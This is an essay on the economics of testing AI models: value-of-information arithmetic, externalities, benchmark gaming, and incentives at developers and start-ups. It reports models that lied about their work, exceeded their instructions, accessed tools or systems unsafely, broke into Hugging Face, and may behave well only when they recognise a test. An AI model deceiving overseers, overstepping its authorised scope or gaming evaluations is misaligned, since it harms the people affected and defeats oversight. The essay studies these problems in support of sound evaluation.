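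Suppose the imperfect test raised false alarms on 60% of sound models instead of 10%. An alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to 6.6%, and a clean result would lower it to 2.6%. The developer would learn something from either result but would release the model regardless, so the test would be worth nothing. With these payoffs, the test is worthless at any false-alarm rate between about 48% and 88%. At even higher rates, sound models would set off the alarm so much more often than flawed ones that a clean result would be a reason not to release the model.

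The value also depends on how likely the developer thought a flaw was before the evaluation. The next table changes only that probability and keeps the original payoffs and error rates.

| Chance of a flaw | Choice without a test | Value of perfect test | Value of imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | \$0.92 million | 0 |
| 5% | Release | \$4.6 million | \$2.92 million |
| 8% | Either | \$7.36 million | \$5.15 million |
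| 20% | Harden | \$6.4 million | \$2.08 million |
| 30% | Harden | \$5.6 million | 0 |

Both tests are worth most at 8%, where the developer is least sure what to do. The imperfect test is worthless at 1%, because the developer would assume that any alarm was false, and at 30%, because the developer would harden the model even after a clean result. A developer that is very confident in its model, or very worried about it, may therefore have a good reason to skip a test that would be worth millions to a developer in between.

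### The evaluation gain formula

In the last of their six difficulties, Gupta and colleagues turn their suggestion of valuing a test by the action that follows it into a formula, which they call the evaluation gain:

$$EG(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(t^*(IG(a))) - U(t_0)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the evaluation, $t^*$ is the best action the team can take on the model after seeing the result, and $t_0$ is taking no action. In the formula for choosing a test, $EG(a)$ would replace information gain.

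In the worked example, taking no action means releasing the model as it is, which is what the developer would do without a test. The evaluation gain of the perfect test is therefore \$4.6 million, the same as its value of information. The two measures differ when the developer would have acted even without a test. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, a developer without a test hardens the model and makes \$12 million, while taking no action would make an expected \$10 million. A perfect test raises the expected payoff to \$19.2 million. Its evaluation gain is \$9.2 million, but its value of information is only \$7.2 million, because the developer would have gained the other \$2 million by hardening without a test. A team deciding how much to pay for a test should compare it with the best choice it could make without one.

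Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem using models that predict which students will drop out. Critics say that evaluations of these models often measure how accurate the predictions are but not whether they help a school choose a useful intervention. If a school has no extra tutoring to offer, a more accurate list of struggling students won't change what it does. One proposal is to test the intervention by giving it to some students and comparing them with students who don't get it. This costs more than checking predictions against old records, but it gives the school direct evidence about what to do next.

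Estimating the evaluation gain is hard because the team has to work out, before testing, what it would do after each possible result. Banks do something like this when regulators make them run stress tests, which can include scenarios with a sequence of decisions. According to Gupta and colleagues, regulators acknowledge that these tests take a lot of money and expertise.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

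OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra changed its decision to release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news, says the launch was only days or weeks away when the company dropped it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so capability alone favored releasing it.

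The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at staying within its instructions and at honestly reporting what it had done. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was not reliable enough to release, and OpenAI shelved it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

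Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most aligned model to date, partly because it was far more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had assumed the next version would be at least as good, it would have missed the problem. Good results for one version can make a developer too confident about the next, and a confident enough developer will see no value in testing it.

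Acting on the result cost OpenAI some sales. The next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, 17 to 47 days earlier. In the meantime, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also sold a smaller model from the shelved generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices appear in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). So OpenAI lost only the extra money that the better model would have brought in. If that was \$20 million a week, a made-up figure, the decision cost between \$49 million and \$134 million. OpenAI also got no sales from training GPT-6.1 Astra, although some of that work may have gone into its successor.

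The benefit is much harder to estimate, because nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if customers had used it. At a made-up cost of \$100 million, shelving the model was worthwhile for OpenAI only if releasing it would have cost the company more than that in damage, lost customers and trouble with regulators, or if the company was willing to give up money to avoid harming others. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The decision came after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, and ignoring the same test results a year earlier might have done OpenAI less harm.

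OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and the results should also help with that because they show how GPT-6.1 Astra failed. A calculation of their value that covers only the release decision leaves out this benefit.

GPT-6 Astra is closer to the hardening option in the worked example. OpenAI concluded from its tests that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. It delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Customers still got the model, but later and in a less convenient form.

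### What lowers the value

A benchmark on which every strong model gets nearly full marks is worth little, because the developer can predict the score before paying for the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training their models on it. If so, the score is even weaker evidence of how well the models can handle new problems.

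OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, so it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. The Critical threshold concerns flaws that are not yet known, so a perfect score on known flaws was a reason to test further but couldn't show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

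A model that can tell when it is in a test lowers the value in another way, because it may behave well until the test is over. Suppose the flaw in the worked example is a tendency to deceive users, and half of the flawed models that the test would have caught now hide it. The test then catches 40% of flaws instead of 80%. Its value falls from \$2.92 million to

$$0.05 \times 0.4 \times 92 - 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 8 = 1.08$$

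or \$1.08 million. If it caught fewer than about 17%, it would be worth nothing.

The developer may not know that this has happened, and then the test can be worse than no test. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 20% and, without a test, the developer would harden the model. The developer still believes that the test catches 80% of flaws, so after a clean result it puts the chance of a flaw at about 5% and releases the model. The test actually catches only 40%, so the chance is about 14%. On average, the developer ends up with \$6.72 million, compared with \$12 million if it had skipped the test and hardened the model.

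Some reassuring results are hard to value because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement if GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way outside a test, but a model that had learned to recognize such tests would also score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is easier to interpret, since a model has no obvious reason to fake bad behavior.

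The value of a test also depends on when its result arrives. A result that arrives after the launch can't affect the decision to launch, but it may still help the developer decide whether to withdraw or repair the model. Suppose the \$100 million loss builds up evenly over a year, a perfect result arrives after three months, and hardening still costs \$8 million. The developer can then avoid \$75 million of the loss, so the test is worth $0.05 \times (75 - 8)$, or \$3.35 million, instead of \$4.6 million. If the whole loss occurs on the first day, the late result is worth nothing.

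Even a result that arrives well before launch may be too late if the model does harm during training or internal tests, as in the Hugging Face incident. In such cases, the important decision is whether to keep training the model, and under what security. After that incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the large frontier run on August 28. If evaluation results had led to the same measures before the incident, those results would have been worth much more, at least to Hugging Face.

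Finally, a developer may be unwilling to act on bad news. If it would release the model whatever the result, even a perfect test is worth nothing for the release decision. If there is a 50% chance that managers would overrule an alarm, the imperfect test is worth half as much, \$1.46 million. Competition can make overruling more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*openai says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions do restrict the company, but the effect of a bad result would still depend partly on what other companies had done.

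A developer can make its tests more valuable by writing down in advance what it will do after each result. OpenAI did some of this by defining its Critical threshold before GPT-6 Astra reached it. This also lets the team spot tests that serve no purpose, because they will have the same action written next to every result.

### Harms without an agreed probability

The worked example assumes a 5% chance of a flaw, but nobody knows the equivalent probability for rare and severe harms. No model has yet caused a catastrophe from which to estimate it, and experts who have thought about it for years disagree by factors of a thousand or more. Someone could reasonably object that the calculation can't be done, and that using a guess only makes the answer look more precise than it is.

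The usual reply is that a developer only needs to know which side of a break-even point the probability is on, not its exact value. Suppose the imperfect test costs \$1 million. With the original payoffs, it is worth buying if the chance of a flaw is between 2.4% and 24%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 3% and one who thinks it is 20% would disagree about whether to harden an untested model, but both should want the test. The size of the harm can also be uncertain. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the test is worth buying for any total harm between \$260 million and nearly \$3 billion.

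A developer can choose between some tests without estimating how likely the flaw is. If one test catches more flaws than another, raises fewer false alarms and costs the same, it is at least as good a purchase.

For ordinary flaws, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers about refunds, I would expect this reply to be good enough, 

because companies have records of similar failures and can narrow the range. It works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a flaw would cost the developer \$10 billion and hardening still costs \$8 million. A perfect test priced at \$1 million is then worth buying if the chance of a flaw is above roughly 1 in 10,000. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 100 would buy it, and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would not. The calculation shows them exactly what they disagree about, but it can't tell them who is right. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate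 is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and no developer has released 30,000 comparable models.

A developer that is unsure which of the two experts to believe could average their estimates. With equal weights, the average is about 0.5%, far above the break-even point, so the developer should buy the test. But almost all of that average comes from the more worried expert, and the other expert will object to the equal weights, so the developer still has to decide how much to trust each of them.

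Gupta and colleagues describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with a similar problem. It estimates the whole distribution of harmful outcomes, not just the average, and requires extra defenses and safety margins where the estimates are too uncertain. An AI developer could likewise add defenses to any model for which it can't rule out a severe flaw. But nuclear regulators have decades of records from similar plants to help them decide how large a margin to require, while AI developers replace their best models within months. A developer also has a reason to choose a small margin if it keeps the earnings from a release while others bear most of the harm.

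## Why a developer's own interest can buy too little testing

In the worked example, a flaw causes \$500 million of harm. The developer bears \$100 million of it, and users, bystanders and other companies bear the other \$400 million. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The imperfect test is worth \$2.92 million to the developer, but that figure leaves out the harm to others.

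Including the harm raises the value of catching a flaw. In 4% of cases the alarm catches a flaw, and hardening the model then loses \$8 million in earnings but prevents \$500 million of harm, a net gain of \$492 million. In another 9.5% of cases the alarm is false, and hardening a sound model wastes \$8 million, as before.

$$0.04 \times 492 - 0.095 \times 8 = 18.92$$

Without the test, the developer would release the model untested. Compared with that, the test is worth \$18.92 million to society as a whole, including the developer. If the test costs \$10 million, the developer would lose about \$7.1 million by buying it, so it would not buy it, even though society as a whole would gain about \$8.9 million.

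The general argument assumes that the developer pays the whole cost of a test, that part of the harm the test prevents would have fallen on others, that rivals gain when the developer delays a launch, and that competitors and the public can use the findings without paying. A developer that considers only its own interest stops when another dollar of testing would bring it less than a dollar in benefit. If these assumptions hold, that dollar would still have brought more than a dollar in benefit to society as a whole.

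### When caution could replace the test

The \$18.92 million assumes that the developer would release the model untested if it didn't buy the test. A developer that counted all the harm would instead harden the model and make \$12 million, because it would expect to lose \$5 million by releasing it untested ($20 - 0.05 \times 500 = -5$). With the test, society gets \$13.92 million on average, only \$1.92 million more than if the developer hardened the model every time. If the test cost \$10 million, it would not be worth buying, and society would do better if someone made the developer harden the model.

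Hardening is a good substitute here because it always works and is fairly cheap. In other cases, the only alternative to releasing a model is to drop it and earn nothing. The table compares the two situations without subtracting the price of the test.

| Alternative to release | Value of test to developer | Value to society, compared with untested release | Value to society, compared with its best choice without a test |
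|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the model | \$2.92 million | \$18.92 million | \$1.92 million |
| Drop the model | \$1.3 million | \$17.3 million | \$12.3 million |

In the second row, buying the \$10 million test is the best choice for society, and the developer still won't do it. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra instead of quickly repairing it, which suggests that cheap and reliable hardening isn't always available. (The table treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit of the product. If customers gain more than they pay, dropping a sound model costs society more.)

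### How well the premises hold

The claim that the developer pays the whole cost is the least accurate of the four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. Outside evaluators also bring some of their own money and staff, but nobody compensates a developer for a late launch.

The premise that others bear part of the harm has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. It gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't include.

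The usual objection is that a company with a dangerous product loses its reputation, and fear of this does make companies test. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that offensive and otherwise sensitive content "gets very intensive evaluation", especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic. Another said that companies worry about toxicity as part of managing corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. Evaluation reports also covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, perhaps partly because it is easier to measure, as a third interviewee suggested.

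Concern for its reputation can also discourage a company from looking for problems or disclosing what it finds. One interviewee said companies report nothing on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Fear that findings will be used in court can have the same effect.

In the worked example, each extra percentage point of the harm that the developer bears adds \$200,000 to the test's value to the developer, as long as it would otherwise release the model. If bad publicity raised the developer's share from 20% to 30%, the test would be worth \$4.92 million to it, which is still too little for it to buy a \$10 million test. For harm that nobody can trace, the share may be close to zero, and below about 5% the developer wouldn't use the test even if it were free.

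The premise about rivals matters when testing delays sales. Suppose the imperfect test costs \$2.5 million and the delay loses the developer another \$1 million in sales, \$800,000 of which goes to a competitor with a similar product. The developer's total cost is \$3.5 million, so it skips the test. Society's cost is only \$2.7 million, because the competitor still made \$800,000 of those sales. If the competitor's product is more dangerous, however, the switch does harm, and the developer can fairly argue that waiting would protect the public less than it seems.

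Rivalry discourages caution less when companies think the technology is very dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but don't race at all if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. In a situation like this, a test that convinced both firms that the risk was high would be very valuable to both, but each would have to trust the result.

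Customers may also insist on testing, and then the careful company wins the sale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition does not always reduce safety, since coordination, liability and the benefits of a reliable system can all change the outcome. But customers mostly insist on tests of what could hurt them. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that strangers can't use the model to attack a hospital.

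The last premise is that others use the findings without paying. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra uncovered two unreported flaws in Chrome, and everyone who uses the browser would benefit from fixing them. A developer can keep some results to itself, but then its competitors have to repeat the work or do without them.

The best objection to this premise is that many tests pay for themselves by improving the product. A test that shows why an agent fails at long tasks helps the developer sell a better agent. Developers willingly pay for such tests, and OpenAI has invested in building difficult benchmarks for mathematics and science. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect too few capability tests. It applies much better to tests for harm that falls on strangers, is hard to trace and has little effect on sales.

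No one knows how much less testing developers do for these reasons. Bengio and colleagues write cautiously that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms, and that waiting for more tests "risks losing market share". The gaps in the evidence they list include how to encourage developers to adopt safety measures and how well those measures work in real use. The claim that developers underspend therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning and on what people in the industry say, not on a measured shortfall.

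### Safety along the supply chain

Many companies that use AI get their model from someone else, as the customer-service company does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which a single provider sells a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and the provider bears none of it directly.

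The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. Firm $i$'s cost per unit of output is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model and $b$ sets how much imperfect training adds. The amounts of safety data from the provider and the firm are $n$ and $k_i$. The exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular firm's task than the firm's own data. A larger $\beta$ means that errors fall faster as data accumulates.

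A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts all of that as a gain. For the industry, much of it is a transfer from one firm to another, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, the benefit that a firm sees in lower costs exceeds the industry's benefit by a factor of

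$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the number of firms and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is about 2.3. If $\beta = 1$, each firm then aims for a level of safety training about 53% above the one that would be best for the industry's profit.

The provider, by contrast, invests too little in safety training. It has some reason to invest, because the training helps every firm that uses the model and the provider can charge more for a safer model. But each firm bargains separately and keeps part of the benefit. The firms would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but no single negotiation achieves this. For example, if the provider charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, $\rho = 0.5$, and the firms still add some training of their own, then the provider collects only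 a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

More competition among firms doesn't always help, because it also lowers their profits and so their incentive to invest. In some cases, the total amount of safety training falls.

Tsoy models spending on training, but the same economics apply to a provider's tests, because every customer can rely on them and the provider recovers only part of their value. A provider can invest more than is best for the industry's profit and still invest too little for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The model also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more data. It has only one provider, so it cannot show what a race between providers would do. Its favorable result about competition therefore applies to ordinary faults that a firm's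 own customers notice, where the externality argument was already weakest.

### Training for the published test

Even a developer that spends heavily may spend on the wrong things. High scores on public benchmarks attract customers and investors, so a developer has a reason to train for whatever the benchmarks measure. If a leaderboard covers mathematics and programming in English, the developer can improve those abilities, neglect everything else, and still get high scores without cheating.

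*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as a game between a developer and an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society. The evaluator knows only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know others. The paper proves that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks that omits some relevant ones, no scoring rule can guarantee the best result for society, because the developer gains nothing from working on a task that it knows won't count.

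One proposal is to keep the tasks secret and draw one at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer then has to train for everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

Suppose, for example, that society cares equally about a model's skill at mathematics, $x$, and its skill at refusing to help criminals, $y$, and that the developer's limited capacity means $x^2 + y^2$ can't exceed 1. Society does best with an even split, which gives about 0.71 for each. If the published test covers only mathematics, the developer chooses 1 and 0, which averages 0.5. If the test is secret and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it covers refusals instead, it chooses about 0.92 and 0.39, and the average rises to 0.66. This works even if the evaluator has no refusal test, as long as the developer believes it might have one.

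Society's loss from a secret test is at most

$$4B \cdot TV(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

where $B$ is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task, and $TV$ is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Here they are $\mu$, how much each task matters to society, and $\tilde{\pi}$, how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. If the developer expects the evaluator to test exactly what matters, the loss is zero. If it is confident that nobody will ever test for some danger, secrecy gives it no reason to work on that danger.

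A score based on one task is also very noisy. Drawing more tasks makes the score more reliable but shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. If there are 400 possible tasks, an evaluator that draws 20 per round has made 400 draws after 20 rounds, while one that draws two per round has made 40. The upper limit on society's loss is about five and a half times as high with 20 tasks per round as with two. To stay ahead of the developer, the evaluator has to keep finding what it has missed, for instance through reports of failures in real use.

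Truong and colleagues simulated a developer and an evaluator, using data on how 48 AI models answered 13,542 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They extracted eight underlying skills from the data and assumed that the evaluator knew about only four. When the evaluator never corrected its tests, the developer drifted further from what society needed over 200 rounds. When it did correct them, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The outcome was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

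The developer in this experiment was a formula, so the results don't show how real companies respond to secret tests. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is fair. A secret test mainly changes how a developer uses its budget, so a company that cares little about its score will still spend too little.

### Tesla and the public road

In the Tesla example, the company moves costs onto others more directly. Gupta and colleagues say Autopilot's fatal crashes happened within California's programme for testing autonomous vehicles, but the state's records don't match this.

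Tesla reported only 562 miles of autonomous test driving in California between 2016 and 2019 and none since, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla drove most of these miles in 2016, mainly to make a demonstration video. In its filing for 2017, Tesla wrote that it had tested no vehicles on the state's public roads "in autonomous mode, as defined by California law". Electrek later reported that Tesla drove 12.2 miles in 2019 for another demonstration, and that the safety driver never had to take over.

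Autopilot is a driver-assistance system in customers' cars, and the driver has to keep watching the road. California's test reports leave out systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, including driver assistance (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). A fatal crash in a customer's car with Autopilot switched on is therefore a crash of a product on sale, not a crash in a permitted test.

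This correction makes the case more relevant to the externality argument. In a permitted test, the company employs the safety driver, counts the miles and reports the failures, but in a customer's car, the customer pays for the vehicle and supervises it, and other people on the road share the risk without having agreed to it. If Tesla uses data from those drives to improve its software, it gets information while others bear part of the expense and risk.

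It is harder to show that customers' driving replaced tests that Tesla should have paid for. Customers use driver assistance because they want it, and a crash in ordinary use isn't automatically a harm from testing. California's figures also exclude testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, so a zero doesn't mean that Tesla did no testing.

The expense of testing is unlikely to have kept Tesla out of California's programme. Under rules that the state proposed, a company would need 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could apply to test without one. At a hypothetical \$20 a mile, that would cost \$1 million, and Reuters put Tesla's market value at \$1.5 trillion. Waymo, its main competitor, logged more than 13 million test miles before it received approval in 2023 to charge passengers for driverless rides. Tesla questioned the need for minimum mileage and complained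 about "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and other failures. For a company in this position, the main drawback of an official test may be that other people see the result. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, instead attributes its slow expansion to the company being "paranoid about safety".

Tesla now runs robotaxis in other states and chooses which figures to publish. In December 2026 it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported an earlier claim, made to investors by a Tesla vice president, that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". Tesla decides which incidents are notable, and since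 American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would be almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Other road users would benefit from a more informative count, but they aren't Tesla's customers.

### Inside the company

The person who decides whether to run a test may have different incentives from the company. Suppose the imperfect test costs \$500,000 and is worth a net \$2.42 million to the company. A product manager will get a \$200,000 bonus for launching this quarter, but the test would delay the launch until next quarter. If the flaw causes losses a year later, the manager won't pay for them. A manager who controls the testing budget and thinks only of the bonus will therefore skip the test, leaving both the company and others worse off.

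Giving the testing budget to a safety team with no launch target can shift the bias towards too much testing, because the team has good reason to find flaws but doesn't bear the lost sales. The team also needs the power to delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model too early so that the company can meet its release date. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and criticises companies for publishing evaluations only after releasing the models. Neither work measures how often such pressure changes a decision, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company doesn't always put its launch date first.

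For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other organisations with few resources. The study predates today's models, but it shows what happens when both money and outside scrutiny are scarce. Training the same model several times on the same data can produce different faults, so large companies often train several versions and use the best. Only the most technologically advanced company in the study did this. A pet-care start-up said it couldn't afford to. Its model sometimes got worse after retraining on new data, so it put off adding more varied data until users' needs made this unavoidable.

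Investors added to the problem. Hopkins and Booth found that teams often used a model's accuracy to satisfy investors, which could lead them to neglect the variety of their data. An accuracy score is easy to show to investors, while varied data mostly benefits users whom the model would otherwise serve badly. An interviewee at a property company described colleagues who ignored any analysis that contradicted what they already believed, so even a cheap test had no value to them.

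Several interviewees relied on users to catch their models' mistakes. One, at a medical start-up, called its model's blind spots "low risk" because the worst outcome was a \$300 procedure instead of one costing \$50 to \$60. Someone other than the start-up would pay the extra \$240 to \$250. Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might not consider the risk low.

Lack of money is less prominent in the more recent interviews by Reuel and colleagues, from September 2025, which include people at for-profit developers. One interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that evaluations let companies make an informed decision "based on their risk tolerance". This is a sensible reason to test, but the people who would suffer from a failure might tolerate less risk than the company does. The study included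 only ten interviews, all about social impacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are or whether they extend to tests for dangerous abilities.

Who holds the budget and who earns a bonus also affect which remedies will work. A fine changes what the company stands to lose, but the product manager in the example would still skip the test unless the company also changed the bonus or let someone else decide.

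## How much evaluation is enough

A product manager working towards a launch bonus will tend to stop testing too soon, while a safety team with no launch target may never want to stop. To judge between them, a company needs a standard for when it has tested enough. People use at least four standards, often without saying which.

Suppose a start-up has built an agent that handles prescription renewals for a hospital. Each test run costs \$1.84, the average on the agent leaderboard, so the start-up's \$10,000 testing budget buys about 5,400 runs. The hospital wants good evidence that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, which takes about 30,000 runs in total, or another \$45,000. An economist would ask whether the extra runs could change what anyone does, and they might not if a pharmacist checks every renewal anyway. A campaigner who worries about the whole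 industry might instead ask what share of its spending each developer puts into safety.

The start-up's standard is easy to apply and common wherever money is short, but it depends on the start-up's bank balance rather than on the agent. If an investor doubled the testing budget, the amount of testing that counts as "enough" would double too, although the agent would be no more dangerous. The other three standards at least give a reason for stopping.

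### Testing until the next dollar buys too little

Economists would usually recommend testing until another dollar buys less than a dollar of value. Tests often come in stages, so a team can apply this rule again after each result.

In the earlier example, the developer's model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The developer can buy an imperfect test for \$500,000, with a net value of \$2.42 million, or a perfect test for \$3 million, with a net value of \$1.6 million. It can also buy the imperfect test first and then decide whether to buy the perfect one.

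If the cheap test raises no alarm, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1.2%. The perfect test would then be worth only about \$1.06 million to the developer, who should release the model without buying it. If the cheap test raises an alarm, the chance of a flaw rises to about 30%, and without more testing the developer would harden the model. But about 70% of the models that set off the alarm are sound, and the perfect test would save \$8 million each time it cleared one. The perfect test is therefore worth about \$5.63 million after an alarm, and the developer should buy it.

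An alarm occurs 13.5% of the time, so the staged plan costs $0.5 + 0.135 \times 3 = 0.905$ million dollars on average. Its net value is

$$2.92 + 0.135 \times 5.63 - 0.905 \approx 2.78$$

or \$2.78 million, which is better than either test alone.

Repeating the cheap test would be poor value. Even if the two runs' errors were independent, a second run would be worth only about \$60,000 after a clean result. After an alarm, it would be worth nothing, because even a clean second result would leave the chance of a flaw at 8.6%, and the developer prefers to harden at anything above 8%.

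A regulator that counted all \$500 million of the harm could reach a different answer with the same rule. After a clean result on the cheap test, the remaining 1.2% chance of a flaw would still make the perfect test worth \$5.7 million to society. The regulator would want the perfect test after either result, so it would skip the cheap one and save \$500,000.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

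The hospital wants a stated level of evidence, whatever it costs. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The hospital can ask how high $p$ could be before a clean record became very unlikely, say less than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

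Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 100, and after 30,000 it is about 1 in 10,000. The table gives the cost at \$1.84 a trial and at \$475 a trial, roughly what PaperBench costs for each paper an agent tries to reproduce.

| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean trials | At \$1.84 each | At \$475 each |
|---|---|---|---|
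| 1 in 100 | 300 | \$552 | \$142,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | \$5,520 | \$1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | \$55,200 | \$14 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | \$5.5 million | \$1.4 billion |

For short tasks, \$55,200 is a small sum for a large developer. Paying for this kind of evidence gets much harder when tasks are long or the acceptable failure rate is very low.

Even a good agent can fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the hospital allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 trials. If the start-up changes the agent after a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials were of a different system. The hospital should also ask how many times the start-up has attempted the test. An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5% chance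 of passing without a failure on each attempt, and about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

The formula doesn't determine which failure rate the hospital should demand. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million renewals would produce 100 dangerous mistakes. If a pharmacist caught all of them at a cost of \$50 each, they would cost \$5,000 in total, and spending \$55,200 on tests would be hard to justify. If some of the mistakes killed patients, the hospital should probably demand a much lower rate.

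The calculation also goes wrong if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the start-up reaches 30,000 trials by running 300 cases 100 times each. It learns a lot about those 300 cases, but it will miss any fault that appears only in other kinds of cases. As evidence about the variety of cases the hospital sees, the test is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000.

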